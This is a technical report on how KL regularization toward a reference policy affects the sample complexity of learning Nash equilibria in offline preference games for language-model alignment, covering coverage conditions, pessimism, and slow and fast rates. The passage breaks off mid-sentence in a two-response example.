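# How KL regularization toward a reference policy changes sample complexity in offline preference games

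## The regularized preference game and what it means to learn it from fixed data

A preference game is a two-player zero-sum game in which each player submits a response to a prompt and the payoff is how often people prefer one response to the other. Researchers use it to model alignment, the stage of training that adjusts a language model to human judgments. Each player's strategy is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, as a language model does. Most versions also lower a player's payoff as its policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

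In the offline problem, the learner has a fixed set of past comparisons and cannot ask for more. Its sample complexity is the number of comparisons it needs to come within ε of the solution. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, proved a guarantee for the penalized game that needs about 1/ε² comparisons. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, and Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, reduced this to about 1/ε with simpler algorithms. At ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from some multiple of 10,000 comparisons to some multiple of 100. How much this improvement matters depends on what "within ε" means when the payoffs include a penalty, and on which responses the dataset contains.

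### Comparisons, scores and cycles

Annotators find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade either one alone. The general preference model represents these comparisons with a probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for a prompt x. The only condition is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and its early rivals, usually rests on a much stronger assumption. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives each response a single score R(x, y) and sets

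P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(R(x, y)) / [exp(R(x, y)) + exp(R(x, y′))].

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% for an option that scores one point higher. Because each option has a single numerical score, the model also forces preferences to be transitive, so if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C.

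Real groups can violate this even when every member is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which brought the preference game into language-model training, gives an example with three annotators and three responses. The first annotator ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst. The second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3. A Bradley–Terry score would need R(y₁) > R(y₂) > R(y₃) > R(y₁), which is impossible.

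Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward score can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. They also proved that, when at least three annotators draw their rankings from a broad family of random models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result does not measure how many of the responses a model would plausibly give belong to a cycle. Bradley–Terry can fail even when there are no cycles. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula requires about 69% to prefer A to C, but the actual share can differ.

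*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that when scores are fitted to cyclic preferences, the randomness of training will probably leave one option with a slightly higher score. The model then leans toward that option although it is no better than the rest. Munos and colleagues work out a similar case with three types of people in nearly equal numbers. The highest-reward policy always gives y₁ if one particular type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always gives y₂ if that type makes up slightly more.

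Some direct evidence also supports comparing responses jointly. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting checkpoints on the same data. The preference model was more accurate on reasoning questions, scoring 80.7% against 74.2% with a two-billion-parameter base and 94.8% against 87.8% with an eight-billion-parameter base. The two were close on chat and safety questions. A model that reads both responses together may find errors more easily, so these results do not establish that cycles caused the difference on reasoning questions.

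The game needs no score. Player 1 picks a policy π₁ and player 2 picks π₂. Each samples a response, and player 1's payoff is P(π₁ ≻ π₂), the preference probability averaged over prompts and sampled responses. Player 2 receives one minus that; subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes the game zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In the three-response cycle, a policy that always gives y₁ loses two times in three to y₃, whereas a policy that gives each response a third of the time has a payoff of exactly 1/2 against any policy, so this even mixture is the equilibrium. In the nearly balanced population of Munos and colleagues, the equilibrium changes only slightly as the numbers of each type change, without jumping from one response to another.

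### The KL penalty and the objective

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three responses and π always gives the first, the divergence is log 3, about 1.10. If π ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives, the divergence is infinite, which is why the theory considers only policies that stay within the reference policy's set of possible responses.

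With the divergence averaged over prompts, the regularized objective of Munos and colleagues is

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − (1/η) KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

Player 1 maximizes J and player 2 minimizes it. The first term is the payoff of the unregularized preference game. The second subtracts a penalty for player 1's departure from the reference policy. The third adds the corresponding penalty for player 2, since a higher J is worse for player 2.

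The parameter η is the inverse regularization strength, so a large η means a weak penalty. At η = 1, moving from an even spread over three responses to a single one incurs a penalty of 1.10, more than any possible gain in win rate. At η = 10, the penalty for the same move is 0.11, so the move can be worthwhile.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model tends to be more accurate on responses like those in its training data, which the reference policy may have produced. A developer may also want the new policy to stay near one already known to be safe. Ye and colleagues add that annotators have limited time and attention and make mistakes, so a policy should not fit their labels too closely.

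Many papers, including *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), write β for the coefficient that multiplies the KL divergence, where this report writes 1/η.

| Work | Coefficient on the KL term | Reference policy | Range of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | τ | μ | 0 to 1 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1/η | π₀ | 0 to 1 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | β | π^ref | 0 to 1 |
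| Wu and colleagues | 1/η | π₀ | 0 to 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/η | π_ref | −1 to 1 |

Some of the notation is easy to misread even with this table. Munos and colleagues use η with a subscript for a learning rate. Ye and colleagues switch to using η for the KL coefficient itself in their experiments, so their "η = 0.1" is a weak penalty.

The range of payoffs also affects the bounds. Rescaling a preference probability P to 2P − 1 changes its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and doubles every payoff difference. If the penalty is unchanged, the rescaled game at η has the same equilibrium as the original game at 2η, and its gaps are twice as large. A bound that grows like η³ can therefore differ by a factor of eight between two papers that describe the same problem.

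When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the preference game and ordinary reward maximization agree on the best response if policies are unconstrained, but they can disagree under a constraint or penalty. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses scored 0, log 9 and log 2, where policies must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses gives the highest average score, but always giving the third beats that mixture with probability 50/99. The game does reduce to reward maximization if the payoff is the log-odds of preference instead of its probability, as Ye and colleagues observe. The log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so the game splits into two separate reward problems.

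### Best responses and the equilibrium

The KL penalty gives each player's best reply an explicit formula. Hold player 2's policy fixed and let f(y) be the probability that response y beats it. Player 1 has to trade win rate against penalty. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the quantity f(y) − (1/η) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] must take the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

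π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(η f(y)).

This is a softmax. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential factor that grows with the response's win rate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The same formula holds for player 2, with win rates against player 1. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the exponential factor limits how far any best reply can depart from the reference policy, and some of the fast-rate proofs rely heavily on this limit.

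If the reference policy in the earlier three-response cycle gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the opponent plays that policy, the responses have win rates of 0.517, 0.450 and 0.533. Without a penalty, the best reply is to give y₃ every time. With the KL penalty at η = 1, the best reply is (0.51, 0.29, 0.21), which is close to the reference policy. At η = 10 it is (0.56, 0.17, 0.27). Even at η = 100, about a third of the probability stays on y₁, because y₁ has a much higher reference probability than y₃ and only a slightly lower win rate.

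The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. The preference term is linear in each player's policy, so the KL terms make J strictly concave in π₁ and strictly convex in π₂. Existence follows from the minimax theorem, and uniqueness follows from the strict concavity and convexity. At the equilibrium, each policy is the softmax reply to the other. Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J, so the two equilibrium policies are the same and the value of the game is 1/2.

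Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique by comparing two candidate equilibria. At each candidate, neither player can gain by moving toward the other candidate. Adding up these conditions cancels every preference term, because P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) always sum to 1, and leaves −1/η times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. The conditions require this quantity to be at least zero. Since KL divergences are never negative, they must all be zero, so the candidates are the same. Without the KL penalty, the last step fails. For example, if two responses are equally good, an equilibrium can split probability between them in any way.

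*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the regularized solution with the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in economics in 1995. In this equilibrium, players favor better actions but do not always choose the best one.

### Two gaps

A learner working from finite data will not hit the equilibrium exactly, so the theory needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual choice is the duality gap: what player 1 could gain by deviating optimally, plus what player 2 could gain. The penalty can be in or out of the calculation:

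Regularized gap: max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π of J(π₁, π).

Unregularized gap: max over π of P(π ≻ π₂) − min over π of P(π₁ ≻ π).

The regularized and unregularized gaps are never negative, and each is zero exactly at an equilibrium of its own game. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, make the relation between them explicit by letting η range up to infinity, where the penalty disappears and the regularized gap becomes the unregularized one.

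At finite η, a policy can score well on one gap and badly on the other. Here are both gaps for the cycle above at η = 10, when both players use the same policy.

| Policy, as probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Regularized gap | Unregularized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.010 | 0.067 |
| Regularized equilibrium (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | 0 | 0.076 |
| Even mixture (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.014 | 0 |

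No policy beats the even mixture in the plain game, but it has the largest regularized gap of the policies compared. The regularized equilibrium has a regularized gap of zero, yet an opponent who ignores the penalty can exploit it slightly more than they can exploit the reference policy. This is a small example with mild preferences, and a larger η would move the regularized equilibrium toward the even mixture. Even so, "ε-optimal" is hard to interpret without knowing which gap is below ε. The fast rates proved by Wu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are for the regularized gap.

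Papers differ on which equilibrium they try to learn. Tiapkin and colleagues list several earlier methods that target the plain equilibrium and others, starting with that of Munos and colleagues, that target the regularized one. Ye and colleagues note that when η is large enough for the KL terms to be negligible, a guarantee of ε in the regularized game carries over to the plain game, so the learned policy wins at least a fraction 0.5 − ε of comparisons against any rival. However, the constants in the fast bounds grow with η.

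A smaller difference is that many papers measure only player 1's shortfall, because a developer deploys only one policy. This shortfall is 1/2 minus the lowest value of J that an opponent can force. When both players use the same policy, the duality gap is twice the shortfall.

### The dataset and the policy behind it

An offline dataset contains n records, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for which response the annotator preferred. The labels are noisy. If P(y ≻ y′ | x) is 2/3, a third of annotators will pick y′. Estimating this probability to within about five percentage points for a single close comparison takes around 100 labels, but a dataset of long texts seldom contains the same pair twice, so the learner has to generalize. It picks a preference function from a class of candidates. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use maximum likelihood to do this, while Zhang and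 colleagues use least squares. All three analyses assume that the class contains the true function.

A plug-in learner then solves the regularized game as if the fitted function were correct. A pessimistic learner first lowers the estimated payoffs where data are scarce.

The behavior policy, which produced the responses, need not be the reference policy. The behavior policy determines where the fitted function is accurate, while the reference policy determines where the penalty keeps the players. Ye and colleagues write that practitioners typically collect responses either from the initial model or from some other powerful model. The two policies coincide in the first case but may be far apart in the second. If they are far apart, a strong penalty holds the learned policy close to responses that the dataset may hardly contain.

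This would matter less with unlimited data. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting preference function would then be correct on every pair the behavior policy can produce, even rare ones. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, by contrast, changes with the behavior policy whenever the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. With finite data, the accuracy of either depends on how many nearby examples the learner has seen.

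### Coverage

Coverage measures this mismatch. Wu and colleagues define it as the largest ratio, over all prompts and response pairs, of the probability that a policy pair produces the two responses to the probability that the data-collecting policies produce them.

Suppose the behavior policy gives a certain response once in 100 samples and the learned policy gives it once in four, a ratio of 25. If player 1 makes this shift and player 2 samples as the dataset did, the coverage coefficient is at least 25. If both players make it, the ratios multiply and the coefficient is at least 625. In proofs, the fitted function's average squared error under the new pair of policies is at most the coefficient times its average squared error on the data, so a small error on the dataset can be 625 times larger under the new policies.

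Zhang and colleagues use a less strict version, which measures how much two candidate functions that nearly agree on the data can still disagree on a given comparison. If the class of candidates is simple enough, a few examples are enough to predict many unseen comparisons, so the coefficient can stay small even where the raw ratio is large.

For language models, the raw ratios can be very large, because a response is a long string of tokens and small differences at each token multiply. Ye and colleagues cite RLHF training runs in which the average ratio between the trained and the initial model exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which they had used to collect data for the other. They concluded that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings, and they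 turned to collecting new comparisons during training. So it matters a great deal which policy pairs a theorem requires the data to cover. Some guarantees require unilateral coverage, meaning coverage of every pair in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other deviates, while others require coverage only of the reference policy playing itself.

### Slow and fast rates

A rate describes how the gap shrinks as the dataset grows, with everything else held fixed. The gap shrinks like 1/√n under a slow rate and like 1/n under a fast rate, so four times as much data cuts it to a half or a quarter, respectively. If the gap is 0.2 with 1,000 comparisons in both cases, then with 16,000 comparisons it is 0.05 under the slow rate and 0.0125 under the fast rate. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 400,000 comparisons under the slow rate and 20,000 under the fast rate.

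Comparing only the rates assumes that the two bounds have equal constants, which the theorems do not guarantee. A fast bound has the form A/n and a slow one B/√n, where A and B absorb the coverage coefficient, the size of the function class and the dependence on η. The fast bound is smaller only when n exceeds (A/B)². If A is 1,000 times B, that requires more than a million comparisons.

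## Why pessimistic learning needs about 1/ε² comparisons

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier methods for learning a zero-sum game from a fixed dataset. All four are pessimistic and have the slow 1/ε² rate. Three solve games without regularization. The fourth, by Ye and colleagues, has the KL penalty in its objective, so adding the penalty was not enough to produce a faster bound.

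### What goes wrong with a plug-in learner

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the example of a single learner choosing among several options to explain why caution is needed. One option always pays 1/2. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the data come from the first option. If another option is tried only once, it has a one-in-four chance of paying 1. Its average is then 1, so a learner that picks the highest average will choose it. With ten such options, each tried once, the chance that at least one pays 1 is 94%.

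A larger dataset does not rule this out. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size from 500 upward, there is a problem in which the best option supplies at least 91% of the data on average and the learner still loses almost 0.3 in expected payoff. They fix this by subtracting from each option's average a penalty that shrinks as that option is tried more often, then picking the option with the highest result. Suppose there are 1,000 trials, 990 of them on the best option and one on each of ten others. At 95% confidence, their formula lowers the best option's score from 0.5 to about 0.44, and lowers the score of an option that succeeded in its only trial from 1 to about −0.74.

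Preference games have the same problem. Suppose a response loses to each of three rivals 75% of the time, and the dataset compares it with each rival once. It wins all three comparisons with probability 1/64. If 10,000 prompts each have a response like this, and the learner estimates each prompt separately, that response beats every rival with certainty in about 156 of the fitted games. Without a penalty, the equilibrium in each of these games is to give that response every time, and an opponent who knows the true preferences will win 75% of comparisons against it.

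A weak KL penalty may not prevent this. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) reports training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), a plug-in method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the model's summaries won 55.8% of comparisons against a baseline after one pass through the data. With a coefficient of 0.005, they won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. A variant with an extra penalty that acts as a form of pessimism won about half its comparisons at the smaller coefficient. The experiments were small, with three training runs per setting.

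### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

With a single learner, pessimism greatly reduces the data coverage needed. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the usual guarantees without pessimism require data on every policy the learner might choose, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy the data cover well, so covering the best policy is enough.

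The analogous condition in a game, covering the equilibrium pair, is not enough, as Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*. In their counterexample, player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximize the payoff, and player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimize it. The dataset contains three of the four combinations in equal shares, and the payoffs have no noise. Because the fourth combination never appears, two different games are consistent with the data.

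| | Player 2 chooses b₁ | Player 2 chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 chooses a₂ | Not in the data: 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). Player 1 would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to a₂, and player 2 would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to b₂. In game 2, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). Player 1 would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 by switching to a₁, and player 2 would concede 1 instead of 0.75 by switching to b₁. The dataset contains both equilibrium pairs and (a₁, b₂), which is one of the two deviations from equilibrium in each game. It lacks only the other deviation, (a₂, b₁).

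More data cannot help, because the dataset looks the same in both games. Player 1's shortfall is 0.25 times the probability of choosing a₂ in game 1, and at least 0.25 times the probability of choosing a₁ in game 2, so the two shortfalls add up to at least 0.25. The same holds for player 2, so the duality gaps of the two games add up to at least 0.5, and at least one of them is 0.25 or more. A learner that has both players choose a₁ and a₂ with equal probability has a duality gap of exactly 0.25 in each game, which is the best possible guarantee.

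A pessimistic learner with no opponent could avoid an option missing from the data, but in a game, that option's payoff determines whether the other player's choice is safe. Cui and Du show that unilateral coverage is sufficient for learning an equilibrium and that no weaker assumption is. They add that an assumption that is neither weaker nor stronger might also be sufficient. Their result concerns the worst case, so a particular game may be solvable with less coverage.

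Their two games are not preference games, in which both players have the same options and swapping the responses turns P into 1 − P. Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for preference games. They constructed two in which the equilibrium policy gives each response at most twice as often as the policy that collected the data. Even if a learner knows that the true game is one of these two, its expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it has. The games' payoffs range from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1/8 is a gap of 1/16 in preference probability.

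Neither construction includes a KL penalty. With a penalty, the equilibrium assigns some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so a dataset that covers the equilibrium must contain every pair of those responses, though it may contain very few examples of some pairs.

Unilateral coverage is also hard to check. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call the assumption circular because checking whether the data are good enough to find the equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. Researchers still use it. For example, *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) assumes a version that applies to whichever equilibrium the data cover best.

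### Building a pessimistic payoff estimate

When each player has only a few options, the learner can measure uncertainty by counting how often each pair of choices appears in the data. Cui and Du estimate the payoff for each pair and subtract an amount proportional to 1/√k, where k is that count. They solve the resulting game to get player 1's strategy. Because player 2 wants low payoffs, a cautious estimate for player 2 adds the same amount instead, and solving this second game gives player 2's strategy.

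In a one-step game, the duality gap of the resulting pair is at most about √(C*AB/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. A and B are the numbers of options for the two players, and C* is the largest ratio of how often a pair of choices occurs under a unilateral deviation to how often it occurs in the dataset. This approach does not work for language models because they have far too many possible responses to count.

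Ye and colleagues use a set of plausible preference functions instead of counts. The inputs to their algorithm are the dataset, a finite class of candidate functions, the policies that stay within the reference policy's set of possible responses, the parameter η and a confidence radius r. (They write β for the radius, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient that other papers call β.)

The algorithm first fits a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every candidate P that nearly agrees with P̂ on the data:

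Σᵢ [P(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ) − P̂(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ)]² ≤ r²/2, where r² = 2 log(M/δ).

M is the number of candidates, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The functions that remain form the version space, which Ye and colleagues prove contains the true preference function with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the threshold r²/2 is about 16.8. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a function in the version space can therefore have a root-mean-square difference from P̂ of up to about 1.3 percentage points. But the remaining functions may disagree completely on a pair unlike anything in the data.

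The algorithm then scores each of player 1's policies by the lowest value of the regularized objective over all opponent policies and all functions in the version space. It outputs the policy with the highest score. If the version space contains the true function, that policy's true value is at least its score against every opponent. Taking the minimum over the version space already lowers the estimate wherever the remaining functions disagree, so the algorithm doesn't need to subtract a separate penalty.

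The offline theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, player 1's shortfall is at most

4r√(C/n).

The coverage coefficient C is defined for player 1 following the equilibrium policy and player 2 following any policy. It is the largest possible ratio of a candidate's squared average difference from P̂ under those policies to its mean squared difference from P̂ on the data. Solving for n gives 32 C log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons for a shortfall of ε. In the example with a million candidates, a shortfall of 0.01 requires about 5.4 million comparisons if C is 1, and about 134 million if C is 25.

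A refined version of the theorem can replace the worst-covered opponent in the coverage term with a better-covered one. This adds a term to the bound equal to how much less damaging that opponent is to the equilibrium policy under the pessimistic estimate. Ye and colleagues' offline experiments do not test the theorem's algorithm, because they trained models by ordinary preference optimization without a version space.

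### Where the square root comes from

The proof compares the true regularized objective J with a pessimistic objective J̲, which uses the lowest preference probability that the version space allows for each pair of policies. Let π* be the equilibrium policy and π̂ the algorithm's output. Let b* be player 2's most damaging reply to π* and b̂ the most damaging reply to π̂, both under J̲. Let b† be the most damaging reply to π̂ under J.

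Player 1's shortfall is J(π*, π*) − J(π̂, b†). Ye and colleagues split it into five differences, which Zhang and colleagues restate before giving their own proof.

| Term | Difference | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | J(π*, π*) − J(π*, b*) | At most zero, because π* is player 2's best reply to π* |
| q₂ | J(π*, b*) − J̲(π*, b*) | Can be positive |
| q₃ | J̲(π*, b*) − J̲(π̂, b̂) | At most zero, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score |
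| q₄ | J̲(π̂, b̂) − J̲(π̂, b†) | At most zero, because b̂ is the most damaging reply under J̲ |
| q₅ | J̲(π̂, b†) − J(π̂, b†) | At most zero, because J̲ is a lower bound on J |

The intermediate values cancel when the terms are added, so the whole shortfall is at most q₂. Both parts of q₂ use the same two policies, so their KL terms also cancel, and q₂ is the difference between the true win rate of π* against b* and the lowest win rate that the version space allows.

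Every function in the version space, including the true one, has a mean squared difference from P̂ of at most log(M/δ)/n on the data. Under π* and b*, the square of the average difference can be larger by a factor of about C. Taking the square root gives a payoff error of order √(C log(M/δ)/n). Since q₂ is linear in the payoff error, it shrinks like 1/√n.

Pessimism matters most for q₅. If the learner used P̂ instead of the lower bound, q₅ could be positive, because P̂ might overestimate how well π̂ does against b†. Bounding that error in the same way would require data on π̂, which is unknown before training. The lower bound removes this requirement, so the data need to cover only π* against its possible opponents. The 1/ε² rate comes from q₂.

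The five-term argument does not use the shape of the KL penalty. It would also work if η were infinite and the penalty disappeared, which is why η does not appear in the theorem. Some games without a penalty require about 1/ε² comparisons, so an argument that also covers these games cannot give a faster rate.

A second algorithm from Ye and colleagues replaces the version space with an uncertainty bonus, which it subtracts from the estimated preference for each pair of responses. The bonus is large when a candidate that fits the data about as well as P̂ gives a very different preference for that pair. The bound has the same form, with a slightly larger coverage coefficient, but it also subtracts (1/η) KL(π* ‖ π̂). The shortfall cannot be negative, so the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the learned policy is at most η times the 1/√n term. Ye and colleagues note the extra KL term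 but do not use it to improve the rate.

The 1/ε² requirement is thus an upper bound on the number of comparisons that pessimistic learning needs in the regularized game. Ye and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound, which would require a set of regularized games in which the algorithm's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues use the stability of the regularized equilibrium to reach 1/n under unilateral coverage, so a faster rate is possible with such data. Their algorithm is not pessimistic, but pessimistic methods have also reached 1/n in single-agent problems with a KL penalty.

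Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the rate one can prove for a pessimistic algorithm can depend heavily on the method of analysis. In their problem, a single learner chooses an option in each of S situations. An analysis based only on errors in estimated payoffs gives a rate of 1/√n, however good the data are. By also tracking how often the learner chooses the wrong option, they proved a rate of S/n for the same algorithm when the data come almost entirely from an expert.

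## How the KL term turns payoff error into squared error

In the proof of the 1/ε² bound, the KL terms cancel. The proofs of faster rates use the curvature of the KL penalty in two ways. First, the regularized objective is flat at its peak, so a policy close to a player's best reply loses very little. Second, the best reply changes smoothly with the payoffs, so a learner with slightly wrong payoff estimates ends up close to the right policy. Together, these properties make the loss from a small payoff error e proportional to e².

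### The loss from missing a best reply

Fix the opponent's policy and a single prompt, and let f(y) again be response y's win rate. Leaving out the opponent's own KL term, which the player cannot change, the player's objective is

V(π, f) = Σ π(y) f(y) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best reply is the softmax policy from before, π_f(y) = π_ref(y) exp(η f(y)) / Z, with Z as the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

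f(y) = (1/η) log[π_f(y) / π_ref(y)] + (1/η) log Z.

Substituting this for f in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

V(π, f) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_f).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π is the best reply. The loss from playing any other policy is therefore

V(π_f, f) − V(π, f) = (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_f).

Zhang and colleagues prove this identity for both players and build their analysis on it. The identity is exact, however far π is from the best reply. In the three-response cycle at η = 10, for example, the KL divergence between the reference policy and the best reply to it is about 0.050, so a player who stays at the reference policy loses about 0.005. If both players stay there, their losses add up to 0.010, the regularized gap found earlier.

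### From payoff error to policy error

A softmax policy is determined by its logits, the numbers that it exponentiates and rescales. Here the logit of response y is log π_ref(y) + η f(y). If a learner uses an estimate f̂ in place of f, each logit changes by η times the error for that response. Zhang and colleagues then use a standard inequality for two softmax policies P and Q with logits z and z′:

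KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ½ max over y of |z(y) − z′(y)|².

The inequality follows from a Taylor expansion. The KL divergence equals half the variance of the logit differences under a softmax policy whose logits lie between z and z′. If no difference exceeds m in absolute value, the variance is at most m².

Combining this with the best-reply identity gives

loss ≤ (1/η) × ½ × η² × max over y of (f̂(y) − f(y))² = (η/2) max over y of (f̂(y) − f(y))².

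At η = 1, errors of up to 0.1 in the win rates cause a loss of at most 0.005, and errors of up to 0.01 cause a loss of at most 0.00005. Without the KL penalty, a learner that overrates one response by 0.1 and underrates a better one by 0.1 can lose almost 0.2, and cutting both errors to 0.01 only reduces the possible loss to about 0.02. The linear bound, twice the largest error, also holds in the regularized game. The quadratic bound is smaller only when the largest error is below 4/η, which is 0.04 at η = 100.

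If a learner estimates a single preference probability by averaging n labels, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√n, so its squared error is about 1/n. Similarly, least squares over a finite class of M candidate functions has mean squared error of order log(M/δ)/n on the distribution that produced the data, with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic proof of Ye and colleagues takes the square root of an error of this order, whereas the quadratic bound uses the squared error directly and so gives the fast rate without requiring a more accurate estimate of preferences.

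This calculation fixes the opponent's policy and uses the largest error over all responses. In a game, the learner also has to estimate the opponent's policy, and least squares controls only the average error on the data, so a full proof must also show that the error is small on the responses that matter for the equilibrium.

### The bound for a single learner

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, derived a version with an average in place of the maximum. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It considers a contextual bandit, in which a single learner sees a prompt, gives a response and receives a noisy score. If f* is the true average score and f is the fitted one, then

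V(π_f*, f*) − V(π_f, f*) ≤ η E[(f − f*)²].

The expectation is under the softmax policy for some mixture of f* and f. To prove the bound, Zhao and colleagues move the scores gradually from f* to f and apply the mean value theorem to the loss. This bounds the loss by η times the variance of the error f − f* under the policy at some point on the path, and the variance is at most the mean squared error. An error shared by every response to a prompt doesn't affect the variance, so if a learner overrates all of them by 0.3, its policy does not change.

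Nobody knows the intermediate policy in advance, so *Sharp Analysis* requires the reference policy to cover every response. Its coefficient D² is the largest possible ratio of the squared disagreement between two candidate functions on one response to their mean squared disagreement under the reference policy. With one prompt and a separate estimate for each response, D² is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. If the reference policy gives some response once in 10,000 samples, D² is at least 10,000.

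The algorithm in *Sharp Analysis* is also not fully offline. It first collects about η²D² scored responses from the reference policy, fits the scores and computes the best policy for them. It then collects about η/ε more responses from that policy and fits the scores again. The first stage brings every score error below 1/η. After that, every policy on the path from f* to f gives each response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the first-stage policy does, so the second batch covers whichever intermediate policy appears in the bound.

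The total is about η²D² + η/ε samples, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. With η = 10, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, each stage needs about 100,000 samples before constants and logarithms. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the result to a fixed dataset and gets about ηD²/ε, or 100 million samples with the same values. *Sharp Analysis* also gives a version that requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, but the coverage coefficient then multiplies η/ε.

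When the data are comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two-stage method keeps the fast rate, but its sample sizes grow by a factor of e^B, where B is the highest possible score. That factor is about 2.7 if scores run from 0 to 1 and about 148 if they run from 0 to 5. In simulations with five possible responses, sampling from both policies gave a much smaller gap than taking the same number of samples from the reference policy alone.

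*Sharp Analysis* also proves that, even with good coverage, some problems require a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε². The fast rate, η/ε, therefore applies only when ε is below about 1/η, which is 0.01 at η = 100. For larger ε, the slow rate, 1/ε², is smaller.

Wu and colleagues extend the single-learner argument to general preference games. They first take the opponent that hurts the learned policy most and compare that policy with the true best reply to the same opponent. Because both policies face the same opponent, its KL term cancels, leaving something that resembles a single-learner problem. The loss is at most η times a squared payoff error, averaged under an auxiliary softmax policy.

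### A game with two responses

Suppose that there are only two responses, A and B, and that a fraction p of people prefer A. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Zhang and colleagues use, A earns d = 2p − 1 against B, B earns −d against A, and either response earns 0 against itself. If player 1 gives A with probability s₁ and player 2 gives A with probability s₂, player 1's expected payoff is

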